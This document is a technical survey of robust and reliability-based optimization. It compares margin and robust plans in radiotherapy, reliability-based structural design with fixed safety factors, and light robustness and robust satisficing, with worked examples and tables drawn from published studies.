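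Van Herk's recipe assumes that the high-dose region fits the target perfectly and that the target neither rotates nor changes shape. It also judges a plan by its minimum dose, which is an imprecise and biased guide to whether treatment will control the tumor, according to *Radiobiologically motivated margin prescriptions*. Margins are still a realistic standard of comparison. All 11 institutions that responded to a survey in *Robustness assessment of radiotherapy treatment plans in Switzerland* used them, although six let planners change the width for individual plans.

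### Planning for a range of breathing patterns

Robust planning optimizes the beam intensities directly over a set of possible errors. Chan, Bortfeld and Tsitsiklis (2006), in *A robust approach to IMRT optimization*, applied it to breathing. They describe a breathing pattern by the share of time p(x) that the tumor spends in each position x. Let dᵥ(x) be the dose that a small block of tumor tissue v would receive if it stayed in position x throughout the treatment. The robust plan minimizes the total dose to the body, subject to

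sum over x of p(x)dᵥ(x) ≥ prescribed dose,

for every block v and every breathing pattern p in the uncertainty set. The set limits how far each share of time can differ from the planned one, based on recordings of patients' breathing. Because dᵥ(x) is linear in the beam intensities, the problem is still a linear program.

Suppose a block near the edge of the tumor would receive 80 Gy if the patient stayed in the exhaled position throughout treatment and 60 Gy if the patient stayed in the inhaled position. If the patient spends 60% of the time in the exhaled position, the block receives 72 Gy. If that share falls to 50%, the dose falls to 70 Gy. The 2 Gy loss is the change in the share of time multiplied by the 20 Gy difference between the two positions. A robust plan can therefore protect the block by raising its dose or by bringing the two doses closer together.

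The nominal plan assumes that the planned breathing pattern is exactly right. The margin plan in this model delivers the full dose in every position, so it protects against every possible pattern, even one that keeps the tumor at the far end of its path throughout the treatment. It is therefore equivalent to Soyster's worst-case model, and a robust plan with a smaller uncertainty set can't have a higher planned total dose than the margin plan.

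Chan and colleagues tested the three plans on a one-dimensional computer model with a 10 cm tumor that moved by about 2 cm. In *Robust Management of Motion Uncertainty in Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy* (2008), Bortfeld, Chan and colleagues then used the anatomy of a patient with a tumor in the lower left lung. The objective was to minimize the dose to healthy tissue, with a prescribed minimum of 72 Gy to the tumor. They had breathing recordings from five patients. Each test used four patients' recordings to define the uncertainty set and the fifth's to evaluate the plans. The table shows the tests with the smallest and largest improvement in tumor coverage over the nominal plan.

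| Average result | Nominal | Robust | Margin | Robust against nominal | Robust against margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose to healthy tissue, one-dimensional model (margin plan = 100) | 31 | 62 | 100 | +97% | −38% |
| Left-lung dose, first test | 17.4 Gy | 18.2 Gy | 20.4 Gy | +4.8% | −10.6% |
| Left-lung dose, second test | 17.2 Gy | 18.0 Gy | 20.2 Gy | +4.9% | −10.7% |
| Lowest dose in the tumor, first test | 67.7 Gy | 71.4 Gy | 72.0 Gy | +5.4% | −0.9% |
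| Lowest dose in the tumor, second test | 64.3 Gy | 71.9 Gy | 72.1 Gy | +11.9% | −0.2% |

The percentages for the one-dimensional model are so large because it leaves out the healthy tissue in front of and behind the tumor, which all three plans would irradiate. If the dose to the tumor is included, the robust plan delivers 7% more than the nominal plan and 9% less than the margin plan.

In the lung patient, the price of robustness is a 5% higher lung dose than under the nominal plan, ignoring the nominal plan's failures. In the first test, that plan gave the worst-covered part of the tumor as little as 66.3 Gy, 8% below the prescribed 72 Gy. The robust plan's lowest tumor dose was 71.2 Gy, slightly below the prescription because the fifth patient's breathing was not always within the uncertainty set.

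The two plans can be compared by turning up all the beams until the lowest tumor dose reaches 72 Gy in every recorded pattern. Because doses are proportional to beam intensity, the nominal plan would need 8.6% more intensity, which would raise its average lung dose to 18.9 Gy. The robust plan would need only 1.1% more, for an average lung dose of 18.4 Gy, about 2.5% less than the nominal plan's. Turning up the nominal plan would also worsen its existing hot spots, the parts of the tumor that receive too much radiation.

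The 11% saving against the margin plan is probably larger than a clinic would see. As Bortfeld and colleagues acknowledge, margins from recipes are narrower than theirs because the recipes assume some distribution of the motion. For a tumor that moves smoothly back and forth over 10 mm, covering the whole path requires 5 mm on each side of its central position. If the planner treats the motion as a random error with a standard deviation of 3.5 mm, van Herk's recipe adds only about 2.5 mm. The study also used the anatomy of only one patient, so it provides little evidence of how much the saving varies with the size and position of the tumor.

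### Why protons need a different method

Safety margins work for photons, the X-rays used in most radiotherapy, because moving the patient slightly hardly changes the dose distribution in the room, so the target moves within a nearly fixed region of high dose. *Scenario-free robust optimization algorithm for IMRT and IMPT treatment planning* (2025) calls this the static dose cloud approximation and notes that it generally fails for protons.

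Protons release most of their energy just before they stop, and how far they travel depends on the density of the tissue they pass through. If a small shift puts bone in a beam's path, the protons stop too early. An error in the estimated density has a similar effect even if nothing moves. A range uncertainty of 3% plus 1 mm, for example, is 4 mm for a beam that stops at a depth of 100 mm.

In intensity-modulated proton therapy, each beam may deliver an uneven dose that the other beams even out. An error in one beam can then leave a gap in the dose in the middle of the target, where a margin around the outside doesn't help. Unkelbach, Bortfeld and colleagues (2008), in *Reducing the sensitivity of IMPT treatment plans to setup errors*, warn that the delivered dose can be much worse than the planned one if the planner ignores these errors.

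A robust proton plan usually covers a short list of scenarios, commonly nine: the nominal case, a shift in either direction along each of three axes, and a range that is too long or too short. The software calculates the dose in every scenario and improves the worst result, a method called minimax optimization.

### The price of each millimeter of protection

Van de Water, van Dam and colleagues (2016) borrowed Bertsimas and Sim's title, *The Price of Robustness*, for a study of proton therapy plans for 20 patients with cancer of the oropharynx, the middle part of the throat. They made plans for setup errors of 1 to 7 mm and range errors of 1% to 7%, each plus 1 mm. They used published models to estimate the probabilities of a dry mouth, swallowing problems and swelling of the larynx.

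| Protection | Average increase in complication probability |
|---|---|
| Setup errors of 3 mm instead of 1 mm | 1.9 percentage points |
| Setup errors of 5 mm instead of 1 mm | 4.4 points |
| Setup errors of 7 mm instead of 1 mm | 7.5 points |
| Range errors of 3% instead of 1% | 0.4 points |
| Range errors of 5% instead of 1% | 0.8 points |
| Range errors of 7% instead of 1% | 1.2 points |

Each additional millimeter of setup protection raises the price of robustness by more than the last, with an average increase of about 0.95 points per millimeter between 1 and 3 mm and 1.55 points per millimeter between 5 and 7 mm. The full price relative to a nominal plan is unknown because even the least protected plan allowed for errors of 1 mm.

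A chapter of van de Water's doctoral thesis, *Optimizing Planning and Delivery* (2015), reports organ doses from an earlier version of the study with ten patients. Four patients had a target on one side of the neck and six had targets on both sides. The table shows the average dose to one of the swallowing muscles and the modelled probability of swallowing problems at that dose.

| Setup protection | One side: muscle dose | One side: probability | Both sides: muscle dose | Both sides: probability |
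|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 26.4 Gy | 3.3% | 52.4 Gy | 16.8% |
| 3 mm | 29.8 Gy | 4.4% | 54.8 Gy | 19.4% |
| 5 mm | 33.2 Gy | 5.3% | 57.6 Gy | 22.8% |
| 7 mm | 37.2 Gy | 6.8% | 59.5 Gy | 25.4% |

Going from 1 to 7 mm adds 10.8 Gy in patients with a target on one side and 7.1 Gy in patients with targets on both sides. Yet the probability of swallowing problems rises by 3.5 percentage points in the first group and 8.6 in the second. The muscle already receives a high dose in the second group, and at that level each additional gray does more harm. Measuring the price of robustness in gray can therefore rank patients in the opposite order from measuring it in complications.

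Van de Water estimates that using imaging to correct the patient's position at every session would allow 3 mm of protection against positioning errors instead of at least 5 mm. In patients with targets on both sides, this would reduce the average probability of a severely dry mouth from 42.3% to 37.4%. In patients with a target on one side, the reduction would be only from 8.0% to 7.3%, which may not justify the extra time and equipment.

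Protecting against range errors degrades the plan less than protecting against setup errors, partly because range errors occur only along the beam, whereas setup errors occur in three directions and can also change the range. Planners can also achieve some range protection by raising the dose inside the target, without enlarging the high-dose region.

The complication probabilities are less certain than the doses because the models are based on data from patients treated with photons. Minimax optimization may also overstate the price of robustness because it is conservative.

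### Equal millimeters, unequal protection

Recent comparisons mostly favor robust plans over margin plans, but the studies measure different things. *Benefits of robust optimization in comparison with PTV‐based planning approach* (2025) compared proton plans for eight patients. The robust plans withstood range errors of 3.5% and position errors of 4 mm significantly better. The margin plans gave a slightly more uniform dose under nominal conditions, although both were well within the accepted limit. *A robust planning approach for respiratory motion in accelerated partial breast irradiation* compared photon plans for 16 patients. The robust plans delivered less radiation to organs at risk than the other methods did, with similar target coverage.

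Evidence that a robust plan spares more tissue than a plan with a margin is convincing only if both protect equally well against errors. *Is robust planning safe?* compares photon plans that use a 4 mm margin with robust plans for shifts of 4 mm along each axis. One target was a sphere 48 mm across, and a 4 mm margin increases its volume by 59%. A region that covers the sphere after each of the six shifts needs to be only about 46% larger than the sphere, because it extends just 2 mm in the directions midway between the three axes. The robust plan could therefore irradiate less tissue partly because it protects less against diagonal errors. In practice the dose falls gradually at the edge, which would reduce the difference.

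Adding diagonal shifts corrects much of this. For photon plans for lung tumors, *Robust optimization of the Gross Tumor Volume* uses 16 scenarios: six shifts along the axes, eight diagonal shifts and the two extremes of breathing. Proton plans need more scenarios because the planner must combine each position with several proton ranges. In *Effects of breath-hold reproducibility*, covering 15 positions requires 15 scenarios for photon plans and 45 for proton plans.

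Some scenarios may be unnecessary for a particular treatment. In *Omission of lateral isocenter shifts in robust optimization*, O'Grady, Castro and colleagues (2026) assessed whether planners could save time by leaving out sideways shifts for prostate treatments with one proton beam from each side. These shifts move the patient along the beams, so they should hardly change how much tissue the protons cross.

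Other treatments need scenarios that include more than shifts. A proton machine often scans a thin beam across the target while breathing moves the tumor, and together the two motions can give some spots too little dose and others too much. *Interplay-robust optimization for treating irregularly breathing lung patients with pencil beam scanning* (2024) therefore includes the timing of the beam in each scenario. It also tests the plan on breathing cycles that weren't used to make it.

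Researchers have not agreed on a standard set of scenarios. A 2024 systematic review by Sterpin, Widesott and colleagues, *Robustness evaluation of pencil beam scanning proton therapy treatment planning*, found no consensus on methods or parameters for proton plans. Researchers commonly use a margin recipe to set the size of the shifts, although *A dosimetric and robustness analysis of proton arc therapy* points out that such recipes fail for protons. The clinical rule in *Comparative evaluation of plan robustness in proton and photon radiotherapy* requires a plan to meet the coverage goal in at least 10 of 12 error scenarios, but, as with the distillation column's scenarios, that share is not a probability of success.

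A better approach is to choose the size of the scenarios by simulating complete treatments. Van der Voort, Van de Water and colleagues looked for the scenario sizes that give adequate coverage for a known distribution of errors in *Robustness recipe for minimax robust optimisation in IMPT for oropharyngeal cancer patients*. When they tested their recipe on 36 plans, 34 had adequate coverage in at least 98% of simulated treatments, and the other two had it in 97.8% and 97.9%. The recipe applies to one type of cancer and one planning method, so another clinic would have to repeat the simulations for its own treatments.

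### When one scenario determines the plan

Minimax optimization can make a plan worse in likely scenarios to improve it in an unlikely one. Suppose one plan gives an organ 20 Gy in eight scenarios and 30 Gy in the ninth, while another gives it 29 Gy in all nine. The minimax method selects the second plan, although the first averages about 21 Gy. Ma and colleagues, in an abstract in the *Proceedings of the 57th Annual Meeting of the Particle Therapy Cooperative Group* (2018), point out that worst-case methods work on a single scenario at each step. They propose including the dose from every scenario in the objective.

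Minimizing the average avoids this problem but requires a probability for each scenario, and the average can be good even if part of the tumor receives too little dose in some scenario. The planner can also use different criteria for the target and the organs. For example, the lung model of Bortfeld and colleagues requires full tumor coverage for every breathing pattern in the set and minimizes the dose to healthy tissue for the expected pattern.

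### From planned doses to patients

All the comparisons above are based on calculated doses, so they don't show whether patients with robust plans had fewer complications or better tumor control. Whether a robust plan is better also depends on how serious a small underdose is. In the first lung test, the robust plan left on average less than 0.6% of the tumor below 72 Gy, which Bortfeld and colleagues considered clinically acceptable. The margin plan avoided nearly all of this underdose but gave a higher dose to the lung, and the study has no outcome data to show which plan would be better for the patient.

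A clinical trial would need many patients to detect effects of this size. For example, the estimated probability of a severely dry mouth fell from 42.3% to 37.4%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need nearly 1,600 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting a rise in tumor recurrence of one or two percentage points would usually take more patients.

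## Comparing reliability-based structural design with fixed safety factors

Well-designed structures fail too rarely for engineers to compare designs in trials, so they compare calculated failure probabilities. Engineers traditionally guard against failure with a fixed safety factor, such as making a part 1.8 times as strong as the expected load requires. Reliability-based design instead sets a maximum failure probability and looks for the lightest or cheapest structure that meets it.

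### Load, resistance and the reliability index

The load is the force on a part, and the resistance is the largest load it can carry. The part fails if the load exceeds the resistance. In the simplest case, both are independent and normally distributed, with means μS for the load and μR for the resistance, and standard deviations σS and σR. The safety margin, resistance minus load, is then normal too, and the reliability index is its mean divided by its standard deviation:

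β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²).

The failure probability is the cumulative normal probability Φ(−β). *Comparative Analysis and Evaluation of Two Prestressed Girder Bridges* (2019) gives the same formula for any weighted sum of normal variables. The design problem is

minimize weight or cost

subject to Prob(load > resistance) ≤ Φ(−β target),

which is a chance constraint with ε = Φ(−β target).

Suppose the mean load is 100 and the standard deviation of the resistance is 10% of its mean. For β = 3, the mean resistance has to satisfy

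(μR − 100)² = 9 × (0.01μR² + σS²).

The table shows the solution for two structures, one with a load scatter (σS) of 20 and one with a scatter of 10.

| β | Failure probability | Mean resistance needed, load scatter 20 | Mean resistance needed, load scatter 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 150 | 133 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 181 | 155 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 218 | 184 |

A code that applies one safety factor to the mean load treats the two structures alike. A factor of 1.81 gives the first structure β = 3 but makes the second 16% stronger than it needs to be, with β = 3.9. A factor of 1.55 gives the second β = 3 but leaves the first with β = 2.2 and a 1.5% probability of failure, about eleven times the intended value. A compromise factor of 1.68 gives indices of 2.6 and 3.5. If weight is proportional to resistance, a reliability-based design for β = 3 would be 8% heavier than the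 design with the 1.68 factor for the first structure and 7% lighter for the second.

### Calculating β for a real structure

Most structures have several uncertain quantities, not all of them normal, and the boundary between safe and failed combinations is curved. The first-order reliability method (FORM), which Zabojszcza, Radoń and Tauzowski (2023) describe in *Robust and reliability-based design optimization of steel beams*, has three steps:

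1. Convert every uncertain quantity into a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Find the point on the failure boundary that is closest to the origin. This is the most likely combination of values at which the structure fails.
3. Take the distance to that point as β, and Φ(−β) as the failure probability.

For the first structure in the example, the load and resistance are both 144.5 at the closest point. The load is 2.2 standard deviations above its mean and the resistance is 2.0 below its mean, so the distance is √(2.2² + 2.0²), or 3.

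The last step treats the boundary as flat, which can make a design look safer than it is. *Reliability-based design optimization using kriging surrogates and subset simulation* (Dubourg, Sudret and Bourinet, 2011) examines a short column for which FORM gave β = 3.38 and simulation gave about 3.19. The column would therefore fail twice as often as FORM predicted.

Finding the closest point takes many runs of the structural model, and an optimizer has to repeat the search for every way the structure can fail in every design it tries. Dubourg and colleagues optimized a bracket made of a horizontal beam and an inclined strut. Using fixed factors took 40 runs, nesting FORM inside the optimizer took 2,340, and nesting a simulation instead took about ten million. The bracket's formulas are quick to calculate, but a detailed model of a submarine hull takes about ten minutes per run. At that speed,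 the three methods would take 7 hours, 16 days and 190 years.

*Threshold shift method for reliability-based design optimization* (Goswami, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to avoid the nesting. Decoupled methods solve an ordinary optimization problem, check the result's reliability, tighten the constraints and repeat. Single-loop methods replace the inner search with equations that its solution must satisfy, which is faster but often gives wrong results. Dubourg and colleagues kept the nesting but replaced the structural model with a statistical approximation fitted to 250 runs of that model.

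### Weights of competing designs

The table compares designs of six structures. The bracket and the column are joined by two steel beams from Zabojszcza and colleagues, and by an offshore wind turbine's tower and foundation from Rezvanipour, Kolios and colleagues' *A reliability-constrained optimisation framework for offshore wind turbine support structures* (2024). The submarine hull comes from Dubourg, Bourinet and Sudret's *Reliability-based design optimization of shells with uncertain geometry using adaptive Kriging metamodels* (2011). Each number in brackets is the β of the most likely type of failure considered.

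| Structure | Optimized without safety factors | Optimized with fixed factors or worst-case values | Designed or selected for a target β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | – | 2,632 kg (2.8) | 1,675 kg (2.0) |
| Short column, cross-section | 129,000 mm² (0.0) | – | 208,000 mm² (3.4) |
| Steel cantilever | 16.5 kg (1.1) | – | 25.4 kg (3.8) |
| Longer steel beam | 25.9 kg (0.0) | – | 50.4 kg (3.8) |
| Wind turbine support | – | 739.1 t (3.5) | 741.4 t (3.8) |
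| Submarine hull, weight relative to displaced water | – | 0.196 (5.0) | 0.236 (6.1) |

Designing for reliability adds 54–94% to the weight of the steel beams and 61% to the column's cross-section, compared with designs that have no safety factors. Part of the beams' extra weight arises because Zabojszcza and colleagues let the hollow steel section's outer and inner widths vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 2%. The lightest cantilever has widths of 75 and 65 mm, so its wall is 5 mm thick, and that thickness has a standard deviation of 20%. A manufacturer that controls wall thickness directly would probably need less extra steel.

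Reliability-based design makes the bracket 36% lighter than fixed safety factors do, but the lighter bracket fails about ten times as often. A fairer comparison keeps the factor-based design's lowest β. That design has β = 4.84 for bending of the beam and only 2.82 for buckling of the strut, so the beam is far stronger than it needs to be. According to a calculation from the published data, narrowing the beam from 202 to 120 mm would lower its β to about 2.9 without weakening the strut, and the bracket would weigh about 1,770 kg, a third less than the factor-based design. Most of the saving therefore comes from removing surplus bending strength, and the rest from accepting more failures.

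The optimization method also affects weight and reliability. For the same target of β = 2, Goswami and colleagues found a 1,495 kg bracket that is 11% lighter than the 1,675 kg design and more reliable.

Meeting the reliability target adds very little mass to the wind turbine's support. Rezvanipour and colleagues optimized the support using the code's safety factors, which reduced its mass from 924.5 tonnes to 741.4 tonnes in one design and 739.1 in another. They then calculated that the lighter design has a 0.021% chance of vibrating at a frequency that the rotor would amplify, which is above the target of 0.01% a year. The heavier design meets the target and weighs only 2.3 tonnes, or 0.3%, more. Since they compared only these two designs, a lighter one that meets the target may exist.

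The reliability-based submarine hull is 20% heavier than the worst-case design because its target of β = 6 is stricter than the reliability that the worst-case design happened to achieve. Under the worst-case rule, the hull is designed with the largest permitted imperfections in its shape and for a depth of 340 m instead of 250 m. With a detailed computer model, Dubourg and colleagues obtained a worst-case design with β = 5.0 at 250 m, but the same rule with simpler formulas gave β = 3.8. Using the detailed model also made the reliability-based hull 17% lighter, so better analysis can reduce the weight needed for a given reliability.

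*Cutting the Double Loop* (2018) compares two ways of designing beams to meet the same reliability requirement. The usual method uses an A-basis value, a strength that at least 99% of the material exceeds with 95% confidence. The other applies a margin to the calculated reliability to account for limited test data. The second method produced beams that were on average 2.4–5.9% lighter and still had the required reliability.

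Other results show how a stricter reliability target affects a structure's cost or weight. In a roof truss that Goswami and colleagues studied, raising β from 2 to 3 increased the cost by about 10%. For a car body in a side impact, reducing the permitted failure probability from 10% to 0.13% increased the weight by 20%. An earlier method had apparently achieved the same reduction with only 5% more weight, but its design reached β = 1.3 instead of 3 on one of the safety requirements. In *Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Large Deviation Theory* (2026), which optimizes the layout of a structure as well as its dimensions, adding a reliability constraint produced more bars, each of them thicker.

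### How codes calibrate their factors

Modern codes, such as the US bridge code, base many of their factors on the same reliability calculations. They replace the single safety factor with partial factors, which increase the loads and reduce the strengths separately. They apply these factors to characteristic values, typically a strength that 95% of the material exceeds and a load that is rarely exceeded.

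Characteristic values remove most of the mismatch in the earlier example. If the characteristic load is the one exceeded 5% of the time, it is 133 for the structure with a load scatter of 20 and 116 for the other. For β = 3, the characteristic strengths have to be 151 and 130, so the required factors are 1.14 and 1.12. If a code used 1.14 for both, the second structure would be only 2% too strong instead of 16%, because its characteristic load already reflects the lower scatter.

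To calibrate the factors, code writers choose a target β and a set of typical structures. They design each structure with trial factors, calculate its β, and adjust the factors until the β values are as close to the target as possible, though some differences always remain. Zabojszcza and colleagues argue that the factors are too conservative because they must cover such a wide range of designs. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) agrees that this is usual but warns that badly chosen factors can also produce unreliable designs.

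According to *Quality Control and Structural Reliability* (2025), a strength factor depends on the scatter V of the strength, any bias in the model, the sensitivity α of the failure probability to that strength, the target β and the definition of the characteristic value. For a lognormal strength and an unbiased model, it is

partial factor = exp((αβ − 1.645)V),

where 1.645 corresponds to a strength that 95% of the material exceeds. With α = 0.8 and β = 3.8, the factor is 1.15 for a scatter of 10% and 1.07 for a scatter of 5%. A producer with better quality control could therefore justify a lower factor, and the study proposes a way to build this reduction into design rules.

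### Choosing the target

The European standard EN 1990 sets a target of β = 3.8 against collapse for ordinary buildings, but only 1.5 against problems such as excessive bending, which cause much smaller losses. In principle, the best target minimizes

construction cost + failure probability × loss from a failure.

Suppose the cost of the structure with a load scatter of 20 is proportional to its mean resistance. If a failure costs 100 times as much as construction, the best mean resistance is about 190, with β = 3.3. If it costs 1,000 times as much, the best mean resistance is about 214, with β = 3.9. A tenfold increase in the loss justifies only 13% more material because the failure probability falls quickly as resistance increases.

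Beck and Gomes compare this approach, called risk-based optimization, with deterministic and reliability-based design. The short column design combines risk-based optimization with a minimum β of 3. Because a failure costs 100 times as much as construction, the optimization gave a β of about 3.4, above the minimum. When lives are at risk, however, the result depends on the value the designer assigns to life, which is one reason for design codes to set minimum targets.

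### Failure probabilities that depend on assumed distributions

Very low failure probabilities depend on the extremes of the distributions, where engineers have the least data. The structure with a mean resistance of 181 has a failure probability of 0.13% if load and resistance are normal. If the resistance is instead lognormal and the load follows a Gumbel distribution, a common model for extreme loads, the probability is about 0.57% with the same means and standard deviations. Reducing it to 0.13% would require a mean resistance of about 206, which is 14% higher.

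One reply is to protect against every distribution consistent with the data. Kanno (2021), in *Structural Reliability under Uncertainty in Moments*, shows how to do this when the designer knows only a range for the means, variances and correlations. But if all the designer knows about the resistance is that its standard deviation is 10% of its mean, no amount of material can guarantee a failure probability below about 1%, because one part in 101 could have no strength. The designer then needs more information, for example from tests that exclude very weak parts.

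Another reply is that β is still useful for comparing two designs, even if it doesn't predict how often they will fail, because some errors in the assumed distributions affect both designs in a similar way. The comparison is less reliable when the designs depend on different uncertain quantities, or when the target is as extreme as the submarine hull's. That target corresponds to a failure probability of one in a billion, but the researchers had no data on the material's properties and chose the scatter of the hull's imperfections themselves.

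### Human error and lost reserves

Investigators often trace structural failures to mistakes in design, construction or use, which the calculated probabilities usually leave out. If mistakes cause a structure to fail with probability 0.1%, raising β from 3 to 4 reduces the total failure probability from 0.23% to 0.10%, and more material can hardly reduce it further. Checking the drawings and inspecting the work may then be a better use of money. Fixed safety factors don't prevent mistakes either, but a heavier structure can survive more of them.

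If a mistake reduced the strength of the structure with a load scatter of 10 by 20%, the reliability-based design, with a mean resistance of 155, would fail with probability 6.3%. The factor-based design, with a mean resistance of 181, would fail with probability 0.6%. The 16% of extra strength that looked wasteful would therefore reduce the failure probability by a factor of eleven.

Optimization removes such reserves, as the wind turbine support shows. The original 924.5-tonne structure had a β of 7.0 for buckling and 5.5 for resonance, while the accepted 741.4-tonne design has about 3.9 for both. The sum of the probabilities of the five types of failure rose about twentyfold, from 0.0009% to 0.019%. The optimized design meets the target of 0.01% for each type of failure separately, but the chance that at least one occurs could be nearly twice that.

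An optimizer can also remove strength that is needed only to prevent a type of failure the model omits. The simpler formulas for the submarine hull did not include sideways buckling of the stiffening rings. Using the worst-case rule, the optimizer made the rings' webs 8 mm thick, compared with 19 mm in the design from the detailed model. It would have made the webs even thinner if the researchers had not added a limit on their proportions from a British design standard.

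Designers can require the reserve explicitly, for example by specifying β = 3 for the intact structure and β = 2.5 after a 20% loss of strength. The structure with a load scatter of 10 would then need a mean resistance of 180, almost as much as with the fixed factor of 1.81. It would still cost about 16% more than the design for β = 3 alone, but the designer would know which mistakes the extra material covers.

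## Fixing the acceptable loss first and buying robustness with it

A designer who specifies β = 3 learns how much that protection worsens the objective only after solving the problem. In some other methods, the planner first states how much objective value may be lost, and the solver then finds the most robust plan within that limit.

### Light robustness

Fischetti and Monaci (2009), in *Light Robustness*, developed this idea for linear programs in which every uncertain number has a range. Kasperski and Zieliński (2019), in *Soft robust solutions to possibilistic optimization problems*, write the model out. With the permitted loss as a fraction ρ of the nominal cost c*, it is

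minimize γ₁ + … + γₘ

subject to

- aᵢᵀx ≤ bᵢ + γᵢ for every constraint i and every value in the uncertainty set,
- āᵢᵀx ≤ bᵢ for every constraint i under nominal data,
- cᵀx ≤ (1 + ρ)c*.

Each γᵢ is zero or positive and limits how badly constraint i can fail. The planner can minimize the largest γᵢ instead of the sum. This problem has a solution whenever the nominal problem does, whereas a robust counterpart may have none.

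In the diet problem, the nominal plan costs 6 and leaves the eater 12 mg short of vitamin C if a serving of apples holds only 8 mg. The table shows the best diet for each of four permitted losses, and the result of spending the same money on apples alone.

| Permitted loss | Apples | Juice | Worst shortfall | Worst shortfall with apples alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 | 0 | 12.0 mg | 12.0 mg |
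| 1% | 5.70 | 0.15 | 11.4 mg | 11.5 mg |
| 2% | 5.40 | 0.30 | 10.8 mg | 11.0 mg |
| 5% | 4.50 | 0.75 | 9.0 mg | 9.6 mg |

Each percent removes 0.6 mg of the shortfall, so full protection still costs 20%.

A cap on cost does not by itself protect against a shortfall. Among the diets that cost at most 6.30 and supply enough vitamin C under nominal data, the worst shortfall ranges from 9 to 12 mg. A planner who stopped at the first acceptable diet could get any of these. Light robustness minimizes the worst shortfall among these diets, which gives 9 mg.

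Fischetti and Monaci call their method heuristic. In their experiments on random and real-world problems, its plans were sometimes about as good as those from stochastic programming or robust optimization, with less modeling effort and computing time. Schöbel (2014) later generalized the method but kept the fixed quality standard for the nominal solution.

One weakness of light robustness is that it fixes every γᵢ before the data are known. Roos and den Hertog point out that it therefore still treats each constraint separately. If each of the ten towns stocks its expected 100 units, for example, light robustness counts a possible shortage of 10 in every town, or 100 in total, when the real total can't exceed 20. Their own method limits the expected total violation, but it can also cap the cost and minimize the violation instead.

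### Robust satisficing

In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon described satisficing, choosing an option that meets a target instead of searching for the best one. Some proposals for AI systems use satisficing in this sense. Robust satisficing also starts from a target, but it searches for the plan that misses the target least as the data depart from the forecast.

Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust satisficing*, apply the idea to probability distributions. Expected cost may exceed the target τ by at most k times the distance between the true distribution and a reference distribution, and the solver makes k as small as possible. Zhao and colleagues replace the reference distribution with a single forecast û:

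minimize k

subject to cost(x, u) − τ ≤ k × distance(u, û) for every possible u.

The number k is the plan's fragility. If k is 90 and the distance is 2, the plan misses its target by at most 180. If the forecast is exact, the distance is zero, so the allowed miss is also zero and the plan must meet its target. The target therefore can't be better than the nominal optimum. If some plan meets the target for all possible data, k is zero.

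This example is adapted from Zhao and colleagues, with different units. A farm decides how many crates of fruit to pick before it knows the price. Picking x crates costs x²/20 dollars, because each crate takes more effort than the last, and the forecast price is $10 per crate. The nominal plan is to pick 100 crates, for a profit of 1,000 − 500 = $500. Each $1 drop in the price reduces profit by $1 per crate, so k equals the number of crates. To minimize k, the farm picks the fewest crates that still meet the profit target. If it accepts losing a fraction ε of the nominal profit, that number is 100(1 − √ε).

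| Permitted loss | Target profit | Crates, and k | Profit if the price is $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500 | 100 | $300 |
| 1% | $495 | 90 | $315 |
| 2% | $490 | 85.9 | $318 |
| 5% | $475 | 77.6 | $320 |

Accepting a 1% loss reduces k by 10%, far more than accepting a second 1% does. The last ten crates cost $95 to pick and sell for $100, so the farm loses little by dropping them. The diet has no such flat region around its optimum, and each additional 1% of loss adds the same amount of robustness.

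A lower k partly reflects a lower target. If the price falls to $8, the nominal plan misses its target by $200 and the 5% plan misses its target by $155. Of that $45 difference, $25 comes from the easier target and only $20 from higher profit. Raising the acceptable loss from 2% to 5% gives up $15 at the forecast price and gains about $1 at a price of $8. The larger loss is worthwhile only as protection against much lower prices.

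### Four permitted losses on a railway network

In *A solution robustness approach applied to network optimization problems*, Ales and Elloumi (2021) tested the same four percentages on a railway network with 23 stations and 210 possible lines. The planner decides which lines to open and how many trains an hour to run on each, up to six. The nominal plan costs 81,742.

Ales and Elloumi generated ten scenarios by changing the number of passengers between each pair of stations by up to 10%. Their model finds a regular plan and an adapted plan for each scenario. It caps the cost of the regular plan and minimizes the total number of changes needed to reach the adapted plans. Fewer changes are better because passengers and staff are used to the regular timetable, and late changes cause mistakes. They ran the model once to minimize changes in the number of trains per hour and once to minimize the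 opening and closing of lines.

| Permitted loss | Frequency changes over ten scenarios | Line changes over ten scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 196 | 37 |
| 1% | 121 | 25 |
| 2% | 93 | 19 |
| 5% | 59 | 6 |

A regular plan that works in all ten scenarios without changes costs 15% more than the nominal plan. This 15% is the price of robustness in the usual sense. A cost increase of 1% removes 38% of the frequency changes, and an increase of 5% removes 70%.

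Searching for a plan reduces the number of changes needed even in the 0% row. Ales and Elloumi compared that row's plans with four other regular plans that also cost 81,742. The others needed 8% more changes on average and up to 24% more.

The experiment doesn't put a price on the changes in the table, so it can't show whether avoiding 75 of them is worth 1% of the cost. The model also caps the cost of the regular plan but not of the adapted plans, which have to carry all the passengers. The same ten scenarios were used for planning and for counting changes, so new passenger numbers could require more changes.

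### From a target to a reliability level

A satisficing plan and a conventional robust plan can be the same. If the farm protects itself against every price within $1 of the forecast, the worst price it plans for is $9. The best plan for that price is 90 crates, which is also the satisficing plan for a permitted loss of 1%.

Zhao and colleagues prove when this happens. Plans and costs must be convex, the uncertainty must be confined to the objective (or to a single constraint), and a technical duality condition must hold. Every satisficing plan for a target between the two extremes is then also optimal for an uncertainty set of radius

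θ = 1 / (fall in k per extra unit of permitted loss).

For the farm at a 1% loss, one more dollar of permitted loss lowers k by about 1, so the radius is $1. At a 5% loss, it lowers k by only 0.447, so the radius is $2.24. The two problems have the same set of optimal plans if, in addition, only one target corresponds to that radius and a slightly stronger form of the duality condition holds. In a knapsack test, one plan often remained optimal over a range of targets, so the relation between target and radius had steps. With several uncertain constraints, the two problems may not match at all.

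The share of past forecast errors that fall within the radius gives an estimate of reliability. Conformal uncertainty sets are sized from the same errors. If a permitted loss of 1% gives a radius of $1, and 60% of past price forecasts were within $1 of the actual price, the estimated reliability is 60%. With 1,000 independent past errors, the estimate is within 4.3 percentage points of the true reliability for all permitted losses at once, with 95% confidence.

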